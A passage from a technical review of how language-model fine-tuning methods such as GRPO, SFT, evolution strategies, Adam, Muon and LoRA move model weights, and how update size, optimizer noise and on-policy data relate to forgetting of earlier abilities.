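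The expected gradient g_i is an average of the same slopes, multiplied by a training signal that depends on the method. A standard inequality then gives

|g_i| ≤ (size of the training signal) × √F_i

so a weight to which the answers are insensitive can't have a large expected gradient unless the signal is large. In reinforcement learning, the size of the signal is the typical spread of the rewards for one prompt, which is at most 0.5 if a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. In SFT, the size depends on how far the example answers differ from what the model would write. Suppose an answer makes up 10 percent of the examples for a prompt but the model gives it a probability of only 0.1 percent. That answer alone raises the size of the signal to about 3.

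This makes Mukherjee and colleagues' original explanation more precise, because the bound is tighter when the training text is close to what the model would write. But it is only an upper bound, so it doesn't show that SFT gradients are larger. AdamW also partly undoes the effect by enlarging the steps for weights whose gradients are usually small.

In a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the 1 percent of weights with the highest Fisher information included 47 percent of those with the largest gradients, compared with 1 percent expected by chance. Zhang and colleagues then trained the model on mathematics, changing only the weights with the highest initial Fisher information. Training 0.1 percent of the weights produced 85 percent of the improvement from full training, and training 5 percent produced 99 percent. Training randomly chosen sets of the same size worked much less well, which suggests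 that the choice of weights matters, at least when very few are trained.

This result is harder to attribute to rounding than the overlap between runs is, because the researchers chose the weights before training and compared them with random sets of equal size. It shows that training a small set of weights is enough for most of the improvement. Full training still gives nearly every weight a nonzero gradient, and Zhang and colleagues note that other small sets might work too.

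## How optimizers, added noise and adapters alter the pattern

Almost every weight has a nonzero gradient at every step, but most of these gradients are tiny, so the shape of an update depends on how the optimizer handles them. Plain gradient descent barely moves weights with tiny gradients. Adam, the usual optimizer for language models, scales up their steps to a size comparable with those of other weights. GRPO with AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay, therefore makes the weights drift at random too, and much of the difference in how far ES and GRPO move the weights comes from their step sizes.

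### Adam's random walk

Adam keeps two running averages for each weight. One, m, averages the gradient over roughly the last 10 steps. The other, v, averages the squared gradient over a much longer period, typically about 1,000 steps. The weight then moves by

−ηm / (√v + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

*A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026) derives that on a constant slope, m equals the gradient and √v equals its size, so Adam moves the weight by η per step however gentle the slope is. In an example of this effect from *Action Shaping* (2026), one part of a small network started with gradients close to zero. Its amplitude peaked at between 0.15 and 0.62 under Adam but never reached 0.0006 under plain SGD.

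If a weight's gradient is pure noise, positive or negative at random with a typical size of s, averaging shrinks the noise in m to about 0.23s, while √v is about s. The step is therefore about 0.23η, whether s is large or small. In *Why is Adam's Update RMS 0.2?*, Su (苏, 2025) used a similar estimate to explain why Adam's typical step is close to 0.2η. In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026) measured values between 0.19η and 0.27η while training four models with GRPO.

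These steps aren't independent, because each gradient stays in m for several steps and keeps pushing the weight the same way. Its pushes add up to about η. After T steps of pure noise, a typical weight has drifted by η√T, and a model with d weights has drifted by

η√(Td)

The ES random walk has the same form, α√(Td/N), with α/√N in place of η.

Zhao and colleagues kept the learning rate constant for 272 steps, so their experiments are a good test of this formula. The predictions in the table come from the formula and the sizes of the weight matrices. All figures are averages per matrix.

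| Model | Predicted distance | Measured distance | Stable rank of the update | Stable rank of random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2B, pretrained with AdamW | 0.072 | 0.070 | 13 | 512 |
| 1.2B, pretrained with Muon | 0.145 | 0.151 | 5 | 512 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.059 | 0.058 | 17 | 599 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.082 | 0.074 | 19 | 817 |

The prediction is within 11 percent of the measurement for every model. With a steady gradient for each weight, the distances would have been about 16 times as long. Most of the length of these GRPO updates therefore seems to come from gradients that point in unrelated directions from one step to the next. *Do We Need Adam?* supports this interpretation. It measured the cosine between the running average m and the next gradient as −0.007 in reinforcement learning and 0.997 in SFT, which is surprisingly high for gradients from different batches.

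AdamW's drift has the length of a random walk, but it is still concentrated in far fewer directions than the drift in ES. Its stable rank is between 5 and 19, so the strongest direction in a matrix holds roughly 5 to 19 percent of the update's squared length, compared with 0.1 or 0.2 percent for random noise.

Adam can also move the weights along flat directions without any noise. Suppose two weights start at zero and must fit a target of 5 for the input (2, 1). The gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), so gradient descent ends at (2, 1). A simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each weight's gradient moves both weights equally and ends at (1.67, 1.67). Both solutions fit, and the difference between them lies entirely along the flat direction. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?*, Qu, Huang and Horvath (2026) prove more generally that, for linear regression with one example,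 sign-based descent finds the solution whose largest weight is as small as possible, rather than the solution closest to the start.

The optimizer's settings affect how much the weights drift. If ε is much larger than √v, the step becomes proportional to the gradient again, and *Adapt or Forget* (2026) reports that a larger ε helped when noise dominated. Momentum, the averaging in m, can keep the weights moving after the gradient has vanished. *ANCORA* (2026) reports that about 97 percent of groups of sampled answers had no gradient because every answer in the group got the same reward. If a whole batch has no gradient, AdamW still pushes the weights in the old direction for about ten more steps.

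### How step size contributes to the gap

At the settings Hoy and colleagues used, the random walk in ES moves a typical weight by 0.00075/√30, or about 0.000137, per step. AdamW moves a typical weight by its learning rate, 0.00001, per step. If both methods followed only noise for the same number of steps, ES would move the weights about 14 times as far. This ratio is an estimate from the published settings, not a measurement.

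Two other settings widen the gap. GRPO's learning rate fell steadily to zero, which divides its predicted drift by √3, or about 1.7. GRPO also probably took fewer steps per task than ES, which took 100. Hoy and colleagues describe a GRPO run as 20 epochs in one place and 20 steps in another, but their distance measurements continue to step 79, which suggests about four steps per epoch. The predicted ratio of ES's distance to GRPO's is 27 if GRPO took 80 steps and 53 if it took 20. The measured ratio after the first task was 87.

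The rest of the gap arises because GRPO moved only 1.0 unit, while the formula predicts 3.3 units for 80 steps or 1.6 for 20. This may be because Hoy and colleagues used the same 200 prompts 20 times. As the model improved, more groups would have had identical rewards, which would have shrunk the gradients. √v would have stayed large because v averages over a long period, so the steps would have become smaller. Rounding could also have erased some of the changes.

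Most of the 87-fold ratio therefore reflects settings, so it doesn't measure how much less targeted ES is. But a smaller step alone wouldn't close the gap. With steps 14 times smaller, ES would need 14 times as many to make the same progress, so the drift would fall by a factor of only √14, or about 3.7. GRPO can use small steps because backpropagation supplies information about every weight.

### Plain SGD and Muon

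*Do We Need Adam?* tests reinforcement learning without Adam's rescaling. The researchers trained three models with GRPO, using AdamW and three simpler optimizers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B. Scores are averages over six mathematics and science tests, and the last column gives the share of directions needed to hold 99 percent of the update's energy.

| Optimizer | Divides by √v | Uses momentum | Average score | Weights unchanged to within 0.00001 | Directions for 99% of energy |
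|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | Yes | Yes | 69.5% | 91.3% | 88% |
| RMSProp | Yes | No | 71.1% | 86.5% | 85% |
| SGD with momentum | No | Yes | 67.3% | 99.99% | 26% |
| SGD | No | No | 70.0% | 99.99% | 26% |

Dividing by √v makes the update dense, while momentum barely affects its shape. Plain SGD changed only about one weight in 10,000 by more than the threshold, despite using a much larger learning rate than AdamW. The differences in score are too small to rank the optimizers, partly because two of the six tests have only 30 problems each. In a longer run of 500 steps on changing tasks, SGD scored 0.6 to 1.5 points below AdamW and still left 99.8 percent of the weights unchanged.

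The SGD updates may be low-rank partly because they are sparse. In a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, 0.01 percent of the weights is about 1,700, and an update with that many nonzero entries can't have a rank above 1,700, or 41 percent of the maximum. Rounding also contributes to the sparsity.

Zhang and colleagues suggest why so many gradients are tiny when a model trains on its own answers. A change to a weight has no effect on the model's probabilities if it raises the scores of all the likely next tokens equally. For example, after a phrase about a cup, a change to a weight associated with drinks in general might raise the scores of "tea" and "coffee" equally, leaving the choice between them unchanged. SGD hardly moves such weights, but Adam enlarges their steps.

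*Do We Need Adam?* suggests that reinforcement learning needs Adam's rescaling less than SFT does, because √v varied 22 times as much across weights in SFT. That figure compares absolute variation, but Adam's steps don't depend on the overall scale of the gradients, so relative variation would be a better guide.

Muon, a newer optimizer, rescales the update to each weight matrix as a whole instead of weight by weight. It takes the running average of the matrix's gradients and makes all its singular values approximately equal. If three directions have singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, Muon moves the weights about equally far along each, even though the weakest may be mostly noise.

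In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, Muon's updates had stable ranks between 359 and 656, or 70 to 88 percent of the value for random noise. They also changed more weights than AdamW's and were 1.7 to 3.7 times as long, partly because Muon worked best with higher learning rates. Yet the two optimizers reached similar accuracy. On a standard mathematics test, Qwen3-1.7B scored 78.2 percent with Muon and 77.8 percent with AdamW.

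This is strong evidence that gradient-based fine-tuning doesn't have to produce concentrated updates. The optimizer can change the stable rank by a factor of more than 25 without clearly affecting accuracy. *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) likewise reports that the optimizer changes the size of the steps and how they are distributed among singular directions. It finds that Muon helped most when a model still had much to learn, and that careful tuning of AdamW could nearly close the gap.

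### Noise from batches and noise for privacy

Minibatch noise, the error from estimating the gradient on a batch, is a combination of example gradients, so under plain SGD it can't move the weights outside the span of those gradients. Each of Zhao and colleagues' GRPO runs used 272 batches of 1,024 answers, or 278,528 answers. Plain SGD on the same answers would confine the update to a subspace of at most that many dimensions, less than 0.01 percent of the dimensions of a four-billion-parameter model. AdamW and Muon can leave this subspace because they rescale the gradients.

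Differentially private training adds noise in every direction on purpose, so that the finished model reveals little about any single training example. It shortens each example's gradient to at most a length C, adds up the gradients for a batch of B examples, and adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation σC to every weight. It then divides the total by B. The average gradient has a length of at most C, while the noise has a length of about σC√d/B, so the ratio of noise to gradient is at least

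σ√d / B

In private training with σ = 1, a batch size B of 1,000 and four billion weights, the noise in each step is at least 63 times as long as the gradient. In an ES step with a population size N of 30, the irrelevant movement is at least 11,600 times as long as the useful movement. The two ratios have the same form, with (B/σ)² in place of N, so private training with these settings is comparable to ES with a population of a million.

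Private fine-tuning therefore tests whether a model can learn from gradients while its weights drift randomly in every direction. Li, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *When Does Differentially Private Learning Not Suffer in High Dimensions?*, start from the surprising observation that the accuracy of privately fine-tuned large language models approaches that of ordinary fine-tuning. They prove that, for convex losses, the harm from the noise need not grow with the number of parameters if the gradients are small outside a few directions. They also find that a few principal components account for most of the gradient during private fine-tuning.

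The explanation resembles the one for ES, but the measurement is of gradients, and Song and colleagues found in experiments that the directions that dominate the gradient can contribute little to learning. The measurement is therefore better evidence that most directions are harmless than that learning happens in the remaining few.

Engineers can also filter noise out of gradients. Ramasinghe, Siriwardhana and colleagues (2026), in *Communication-Efficient LLM Adaptation over Decentralized GPU Meshes*, fine-tuned models on computers with slow internet connections. To save bandwidth, they discarded a random 95 percent of the values that each computer passes to the next, which made the gradients noisy. A separate set of computers occasionally calculated clean gradients. The researchers found the singular directions of the averaged clean gradients and scaled each direction of the noisy gradient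 by

s / (s + τ)

where s is the strength of the direction in the clean gradients and τ is a threshold. With τ = 1, a direction of strength 9 keeps 90 percent of its size, while one of strength 0.1 keeps only 9 percent. They apply the filter to both the input and output side of each matrix, which reduces these shares to 81 and 0.8 percent, and then blend the result with the unfiltered gradient. Their system matched the performance of ordinary training. Because the clean gradients were 20 to 25 steps out of date and still useful, the important directions can't have changed very quickly.

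### Weight decay

Weight decay is a small pull towards zero that AdamW applies to each weight at every step:

W ← (1 − ηλ)W

Here λ sets the strength of the pull toward zero. Weight decay isn't random, but it moves every nonzero weight, even one whose gradient is exactly zero. It is the simplest exception to the rule that gradient-based training doesn't move weights along flat directions.

Weight decay usually has a tiny effect in fine-tuning. In Zhao and colleagues' GRPO run on Qwen3-4B, the weight decay coefficient λ was 0.01 and the learning rate was 0.0000014, so weight decay shrank the weights by about 0.0004 percent over 272 steps, while the whole update was about 0.09 percent of the size of the weights. The effect was much larger in pretraining. Over the 23,042 steps of their shorter AdamW run, weight decay alone would have shrunk the random starting weights to about 1 percent of their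 original size.

Over a very long run, weight decay balances the outward drift from noise. kexue.fm's *Asymptotic Estimation of Weight RMS for AdamW* uses this balance to estimate the eventual size of the weights. In the pure-noise model, each step adds variance η² and weight decay removes a share 2ηλ of the total, so the typical weight size settles at √(η/2λ). With η = 0.00001 and λ = 0.01, this is 0.022, similar to the size of ordinary pretrained weights. But reaching the balance would take millions of steps, so fine-tuning stops long before weight decay can limit the drift.

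### How LoRA restricts a gradient update

LoRA adds the product of two thin trained matrices, B and A, to the frozen pretrained matrix W₀:

W = W₀ + cBA

W₀ has m rows and n columns, B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and c is a fixed scaling factor. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 8, B and A together contain 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent of the 16.8 million in the full matrix. Their product, BA, has a rank of at most 8.

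B normally starts at zero and A at random values. If G is the gradient for the full matrix, the first step of plain gradient descent changes W by

−ηc²GAᵀA

This is the ordinary gradient step restricted to the eight random input directions in the rows of A. Afterwards A changes too, so later steps can use other directions.

Low rank doesn't limit the length of an update, but LoRA does reduce AdamW's drift if the learning rate stays the same. Suppose c = 2 and each row of A has a length of about 1. Random drift in B then moves the 4,096 × 4,096 matrix about 2√(8/4096), or 9 percent, as far as drift in full fine-tuning would. But a learning rate ten times as high, which is common with LoRA, would restore almost all of that distance. LoRA always reduces the number of directions in which a matrix can have changed by the end of training.

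Qu and colleagues found that this restriction can help when fine-tuning uses a different optimizer from pretraining. Llama 2-7B, which was pretrained with AdamW, reached 61.7 percent on GSM8K after full fine-tuning with Adam and 57.4 percent with Muon. With LoRA, both optimizers reached about 59.6 percent. The researchers attribute the smaller gap to LoRA's limit on how far the weights can change. But they chose the best learning rate for each method, so full fine-tuning with Muon could already have used smaller steps. LoRA may therefore help more by limiting the directions in which the weights can change than by limiting how far they move.

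Zhao and colleagues found little evidence that switching optimizers lowers performance. When they fully fine-tuned Llama 2-7B on a larger mixture of tasks, the model scored 52.3 percent on GSM8K with Muon and 50.4 percent with AdamW. The two studies used different training data, so the performance loss that Qu and colleagues observed may depend on the task.

### Restricting evolution strategies

In ES, low-rank structure instead makes it faster to run many perturbed copies of the model. EGGROLL, a version of ES by Sarkar and colleagues, replaces each full random matrix with the product of two thin ones, often a single column and a single row. In that case, each copy needs 8,192 random numbers for a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix instead of 16.8 million. All the copies share the original weights and add a correction to each layer's output, which takes little compute, so many copies can run at almost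 the speed of the unmodified model.

EGGROLL makes the search more efficient but doesn't reduce its drift. Its random matrices have the same average squared length as ordinary ones, so the random-walk formula predicts the same distance. Kaya and Hashemi calculate that, for matrices of this width, rank-one noise raises the variance of the gradient estimate by only 0.098 percent. The update from one step with 30 random directions has a rank of at most 30, but the sum of the updates can have full rank after 137 steps.

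Kaya and Hashemi's method, LOO-ROLL, reduces the drift for a given amount of computation. EGGROLL tests each random direction twice, once forwards and once backwards, and uses the difference in score. LOO-ROLL tests each direction once and compares its score with the average score of the other copies. It can therefore test twice as many directions with the same computation, which halves the squared error of the estimate and shortens the drift by a factor of about 1.4 for the same progress. With equal running time, its accuracy on GSM8K was 2.9 points higher than EGGROLL's for a 1.7-billion-parameter model, 14.1 points higher for 8 billion and 7.9 points higher for 14 billion.

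Noise can also be added to only some of the weights. *CurvZO* (Wang, Chen and Tang, 2026) estimates from the scores which weights affect the loss most and perturbs those more often. This raised accuracy by up to 4.4 points over similar noise-driven methods. The method also divides each weight's step by the probability of choosing that weight, which compensates, on average, for choosing some weights less often. A weight with a 1 percent chance of selection therefore takes steps 100 times as large when it is selected. For the same differences in score, it drifts ten times as far over a long run as it would if it moved at every step. The higher accuracy is therefore evidence that the search is more efficient, not that unimportant weights drift less.

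Hyper-ES, Gu and colleagues' method, reduces drift more directly by searching over combinations of short GRPO updates. With 30 copies and half a billion parameters, the irrelevant part of an ordinary ES step would be at least 4,000 times as long as the useful part. In the 960 dimensions that Hyper-ES searches, it would be less than six times as long. These figures are only a guide, because Hyper-ES uses a form of ES that also learns which directions to vary most.

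Hyper-ES also reintroduces some noise. Half of the 960 numbers control how much of each GRPO update to discard at random, using the DARE method. At a discard rate of 90 percent, the random error is three times as long as the original update. Unlike the drift in ES, this error doesn't build up with every step of the search, because Hyper-ES constructs each candidate from the same pretrained model and GRPO updates.

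## When fine-tuning erases earlier abilities

A weight update that improves a model at one task can make it worse at others. Researchers call this forgetting. It depends partly on how far the weights move and partly on how sensitive the old abilities are to changes in that direction. A large update in mostly harmless directions can therefore do as much damage as a small update in sensitive ones.

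### Distance and curvature

Suppose a model is already close to the best it can do at an old task. The slope of that task's loss is then near zero, so a small update Δθ raises the loss by about

½ ΔθᵀHΔθ

where H is the Hessian of the old task's loss. This is the same as ½sκ, where s is the squared length of the update and κ is the curvature of the old loss along the update's direction. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses this approximation to argue that models should forget less if pretraining leaves them in flatter regions.

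For a random update, the expected curvature is tr(H)/d, the average over all d directions, including the flat ones, so the expected harm is ½s tr(H)/d. For a directed update, κ can be as high as the largest curvature, λ_max, so *PLATE* (2026) gives ½sλ_max as the approximate upper limit on the harm from any small update of that length.

The table's example is a hypothetical model with 4 billion parameters and an old task whose loss has a curvature of 4 along 10,000 directions and 0 along the rest, for an average of 0.00001. The curvatures are made up, but the update lengths are those of Hoy and colleagues' ES and GRPO updates after one task.

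| Update | Length | Curvature along it | Rise in the old loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 87.3 | 0.00001 | 0.038 |
| Directed, with 1.9% of its squared length in curved directions | 1 | 0.076 | 0.038 |
| Directed, entirely in curved directions | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Directed, entirely in flat directions | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The second update lies almost entirely in harmless directions, yet it does as much damage as a random update 87 times as long.

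The formula also predicts how forgetting should develop during ES. The expected squared length of the drift is α²Td/N, so the expected harm is

α²T tr(H) / 2N

The number of parameters doesn't affect the harm to earlier abilities, because extra flat directions make the drift longer without making it more harmful. The harm grows in proportion to the number of steps T, even after the model has learned the new task. Doubling the population size N halves the harm.

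*Why Zeroth-Order Adaptation May Forget Less* (2026) uses the same kind of formula to explain why methods that move in random directions might forget less than gradient-based ones. This is plausible when the updates are equally long, but ES updates are typically at least 40 times as long as GRPO updates.

The formula leaves out the slope of the loss, although a released model is unlikely to be at the exact minimum for every ability. A random update has almost no component along the slope, but a directed update can follow the slope downhill and improve an old ability. The formula also describes loss, while most studies of forgetting measure accuracy, which may hardly change until the loss has risen considerably.

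### Two studies that found forgetting under evolution strategies

Abdi and colleagues used HellaSwag, a test in which a model picks the most plausible ending for a short passage, to check their Countdown models for forgetting. Under ES, Countdown accuracy was close to its maximum after about 200 steps, but HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended about 10 percent below its best level. Under GRPO, HellaSwag accuracy stayed steady.

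The continued decline matches the formula's prediction for random drift. Abdi and colleagues attribute the decline to the length of the ES update and the large number of weights it changed. The formula includes the update's length but not the number of weights changed, so spreading an update of a given length over more weights does more harm only if it increases the curvature along the update.

The evidence comes from one model, one training task and one test of old abilities. The comparison also slightly favoured GRPO, which used a small KL penalty to keep the fine-tuned model close to the original.

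Hoy and colleagues used no such penalty. After each of their four tasks, they tested their larger model on MMLU, which covers general knowledge, and IFEval, which checks whether answers follow precise instructions.

| After training on | MMLU, ES | MMLU, GRPO | IFEval, ES | IFEval, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original model) | 77.5% | 77.5% | 79.7% | 79.7% |
| Countdown | 77.0% | 77.0% | 80.0% | 80.6% |
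| Mathematics | 76.2% | 77.5% | 82.6% | 80.6% |
| Chemistry | 74.6% | 78.0% | 82.3% | 81.7% |
| BoolQ | 73.8% | 78.3% | 81.9% | 78.4% |

ES lost 3.7 points on MMLU and gained 2.2 on IFEval, while GRPO gained 0.8 on MMLU and lost 1.3 on IFEval. The MMLU result is much more reliable. MMLU has 14,042 questions, so the sampling error of each score is about 0.35 points. IFEval has only 541 prompts and a sampling error of about 1.7 points, so chance could explain both IFEval changes.

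The drop in MMLU score also roughly matches the formula. If the drop grew in proportion to the number of steps and reached 3.7 points in total, it would be 0.9, 1.9, 2.8 and 3.7 points after the four tasks. The actual drops were 0.5, 1.3, 2.9 and 3.7 points. Other causes of a gradual decline would also fit these figures.

With 300 ES steps per task instead of 100, the model learned individual tasks better but clearly lost accuracy on earlier ones as the sequence continued. With 100 steps, both the ES and GRPO models were comparatively stable on the tasks they had already learned. By the formula, random drift should do three times as much harm over 300 steps as over 100.

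ES training sometimes helped with later tasks. Accuracy on chemistry rose from 63 to about 69 percent before the model had seen any chemistry problems, so the ES updates were not just harmful noise outside the current task.

Hoy and colleagues also measured the KL divergence between the model before and after each stage of training. After training on Countdown, the divergence on Countdown problems was slightly lower for ES (0.23 nats, the unit of KL divergence with natural logarithms) than for GRPO (0.29). But training on mathematics shifted the answers to BoolQ questions by 0.23 nats under ES and only 0.01 under GRPO, and training on chemistry shifted the chemistry answers by 1.10 nats under ES and 0.07 under GRPO. Qiu and colleagues had reported lower KL divergence for ES on a single task, but these figures suggest that this advantage doesn't extend to a sequence of tasks.

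GRPO preserved general knowledge even though, per unit of distance, moving along its direction lowered general test scores more than moving along ES's direction or a random one. In the formula, GRPO's direction had an above-average κ, but the trained model was less than 2 units from the original. Much of the measured drop occurred beyond that distance, so it is better evidence of how harmful the direction is than of how much damage GRPO did.

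### Whether small training sets caused the forgetting

Ba and colleagues found little forgetting under ES. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on five other tasks, covering common sense, questions that require several documents, Countdown, science and programming. The table gives the average change in percentage points. The first two columns are for single-answer accuracy. In the last two, a problem counts as solved if any of 32 answers is correct.

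| Model | Single answer, ES | Single answer, GRPO | Any of 32, ES | Any of 32, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.0 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.4 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

A fourth model, which they trained on harder mathematics, also kept its other abilities under both methods.

The researchers conclude that ES generally preserves performance and did so better than GRPO. The first conclusion follows from the results, but the second depends on the measure. GRPO did better in all three models when they were scored on a single answer per question. ES did better with 32 answers per question, but a model can raise that score by varying its answers as well as by knowing more. On a test with four options per question, such as the science test, 32 random guesses would include the right answer more than 99.9 percent of the time.

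They suggest that Abdi and colleagues mistook overfitting to a small training set for broad forgetting. They are right that the earlier evidence was narrow, and their own results show that a long update doesn't always erase old abilities. But they did not vary the size of the training set while keeping everything else the same, so they have not shown that its small size was the cause.

There are also reasons to doubt that overfitting explains the forgetting. Training with GRPO on the same 200 Countdown problems did not reduce accuracy on HellaSwag. Hoy and colleagues used 200 problems per task and found no overfitting when they trained on each task separately. Overfitting to Countdown should reduce accuracy on new Countdown problems, but Abdi and colleagues found that this accuracy levelled off.

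Another possible explanation is the step size. Ba and colleagues used half the step size of Abdi and colleagues, and a third of Hoy and colleagues'. The table shows the squared drift of a typical weight, estimated with the random-walk formula and scaled so that the GSM8K runs equal 1. I estimated the number of steps in Ba and colleagues' runs from their dataset sizes.

| Training run | Step size α | Population N | Steps T | Squared drift |
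|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ba and colleagues, GSM8K | 0.00025 | 32 | about 234 | 1 |
| Ba and colleagues, harder mathematics | 0.00025 | 32 | about 630 | 2.7 |
| Abdi and colleagues, Countdown | 0.0005 | 30 | 500 | 9.1 |
| Hoy and colleagues, four tasks | 0.00075 | 30 | 400 | 16.4 |

The two runs that showed forgetting drifted the most. Abdi and colleagues used the same model as the smallest one in Ba and colleagues' study, so the loss on its old abilities had the same curvature at the start. One run had about a ninth of the other's squared drift, so the formula predicts about a ninth of the harm, which a test could easily miss. Different step sizes could explain much of the disagreement. Small training sets may also have contributed, and runs that differ only in the number of training problems would show how much.

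### Changes in outputs as a predictor

Even in a single network, how far the weights move predicts forgetting poorly. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a better predictor. They trained a small network to recognise both handwritten digits and items of clothing, then fine-tuned it to tell even digits from odd ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. The network still answered with a digit, and any even digit counted as correct for an image of an even one, so it could solve the task in many ways.

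Researchers fine-tuned the network many times, using reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on different sets of correct labels. For each measure of change, they fitted a simple curve relating it to forgetting and calculated how much of the variation in forgetting the curve explained (R², where 1 is a perfect fit).

| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence from the original network to the tuned one, on the new task | 0.96 |
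| KL divergence in the opposite direction | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information on the old task | 0.58 |
| Largest singular value of the weight change | 0.58 |
| Change in internal activations | 0.55 |
| Sum of absolute weight changes | 0.34 |

Weighting the weight changes by Fisher information predicted forgetting better than their plain sum did, but much worse than KL divergence. This fits poorly with the curvature account, because the Fisher information approximates the Hessian near a good solution, which makes the weighted measure close to ½ΔθᵀHΔθ. The updates may have been too large for the approximation to hold, or the estimate of the Fisher information may have been too crude. In either case, the formula helps explain why distance alone is misleading, but it is less useful for predicting how much a particular network will forget.

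Shenfeld and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, chemistry or the use of software tools, with dozens of settings. At the same accuracy on the new task, models trained with GRPO kept more of their old abilities than those trained with SFT. A robot-control model showed the same pattern. In the language models, KL divergence on the new task predicted the loss of old abilities with an R² of 0.71.

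Hoy and colleagues' measurements partly fit this account. After Countdown, the ES model's weights had moved 87 times as far as the GRPO model's, but the KL divergences on Countdown were similar and both models lost 0.5 points on MMLU. After chemistry, the ES model's answers had changed much more, and its MMLU score fell while the GRPO model's rose. Two stages of one experiment are weak evidence, but in them forgetting followed KL divergence more closely than distance.

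It is still unclear why changes on a new task should predict losses on old ones, and Shenfeld and colleagues say that they have no mechanism. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) argues that the relevant divergence is the one on the old task. For answers of n tokens with rewards between 0 and 1, it proves that the average reward on the old task changes by at most

√(nK/2)

where K is the average KL divergence per token on that task. If K is 0.02 and the answer is a single token, accuracy can fall by at most 10 points. If the answer is 500 tokens long, the limit is above 100 points and so rules nothing out. The paper adds that limiting divergence on the new task protects an old one only if the two tasks have sufficiently similar data.

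Other experiments have found a weaker relationship between KL divergence and forgetting. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports a moderate positive correlation on one dataset but often a negative one on another, with only six models in each comparison. Abdi and colleagues found that divergence and forgetting rose together under ES but not under GRPO. KL divergence is therefore a useful warning sign of forgetting, but the relationship doesn't hold consistently across methods and tasks.

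*Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) measured how much fine-tuning damaged circuits, which are groups of attention heads that work together on a task. In a 3-billion-parameter model, reinforcement learning preserved more of the original circuits than SFT did. It also learned the new task more slowly, so part of its advantage may come from having learned less.

### Learning from the model's own answers

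Reinforcement learning tends to change outputs less than SFT, partly because it trains on answers the model has just written, known as on-policy data. These answers already have a reasonable probability, so the model can improve by shifting probability towards the correct ones.

In the even-digit task, suppose that for an image of a 4, the original network gives a probability of 50 percent to 4, 20 percent to 8, 10 percent to 0 and 20 percent to odd digits. The closest distribution that is always correct drops the odd digits and scales up the rest to 62.5, 25 and 12.5 percent. Its KL divergence from the original is 0.22 nats. If SFT instead teaches the network to answer 0 every time, the network is also always correct, but the divergence is 2.3 nats.

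Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under idealised conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards converges to the correct distribution closest to the original model's. They also calculated the closest correct labels for their digit task and used them for supervised fine-tuning. The network then forgot even less than it did with reinforcement learning, so the output distribution it learned mattered more than the training algorithm.

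In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) compared the methods in larger models. They trained models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, then tested them on mathematics, safety and the tasks they had not been trained on. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model generated the answers used for SFT. Gains are measured on the trained task and drops are averaged over the other tests, both in percentage points.

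| Model and trained task | SFT gain | SFT drop | GRPO gain | GRPO drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Countdown | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, instructions | 24.2 | 5.6 | 17.0 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, knowledge | 9.4 | 14.6 | 8.4 | 0.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, Countdown | 10.4 | 29.2 | 29.2 | −0.3 |

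Part of the gap may come from step size. SFT forgot less at a tenth of the learning rate, but it did not match the original gains even with more training.

To find the cause, Chen and colleagues removed other features of GRPO. Turning off the KL penalty made little difference, except when Llama learned to follow instructions. Models trained with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that doesn't compare answers within a group, usually learned less than those trained with GRPO but forgot about as little. Shenfeld and colleagues similarly found that training only on correct answers worked about as well as also penalising wrong ones, as long as the model wrote the answers itself.

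The answers have to be fairly recent to limit forgetting. SFT on correct answers from the original model still caused severe forgetting. When the researchers generated new answers at the start of each pass through the data, SFT matched or exceeded its usual accuracy with little or no forgetting. Both versions used supervised training, so this is good evidence that the source of the answers matters.

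Chen and colleagues offer a partial theoretical explanation. They modelled a language model's outputs as a curve with one peak for old knowledge and another for the new task. SFT moved probability away from the old peak to cover the new examples, while reinforcement learning mostly moved the new peak and left the old one alone. With only one peak, reinforcement learning forgot slightly more than SFT, so this advantage depends on the model starting with separate behaviours.

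*A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a similar model. If a share λ of the SFT examples shows the old behaviour, the trained model in the ideal case gives that behaviour a probability of λ. With no such examples, the old behaviour disappears. Reinforcement learning barely disturbs the old behaviour if the old and new behaviours are far enough apart. However, the reinforcement learning target in this theory explicitly includes the old behaviour, so the theory partly assumes the retention it explains.

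SFT doesn't always cause severe forgetting. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) used answers from a large Qwen model to train a smaller Qwen model and a Google Gemma model. Gemma lost a much broader range of abilities, probably because the answers were less like its own. On a science test outside the training data, the Qwen model trained with SFT even beat the models trained with reinforcement learning.

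On-policy data can't be the whole explanation, because ES also learns from answers that the model's perturbed copies generate. Familiar answers limit how the weights move in gradient-based training, but they barely affect how far the weights drift randomly in ES.

### What LoRA protects

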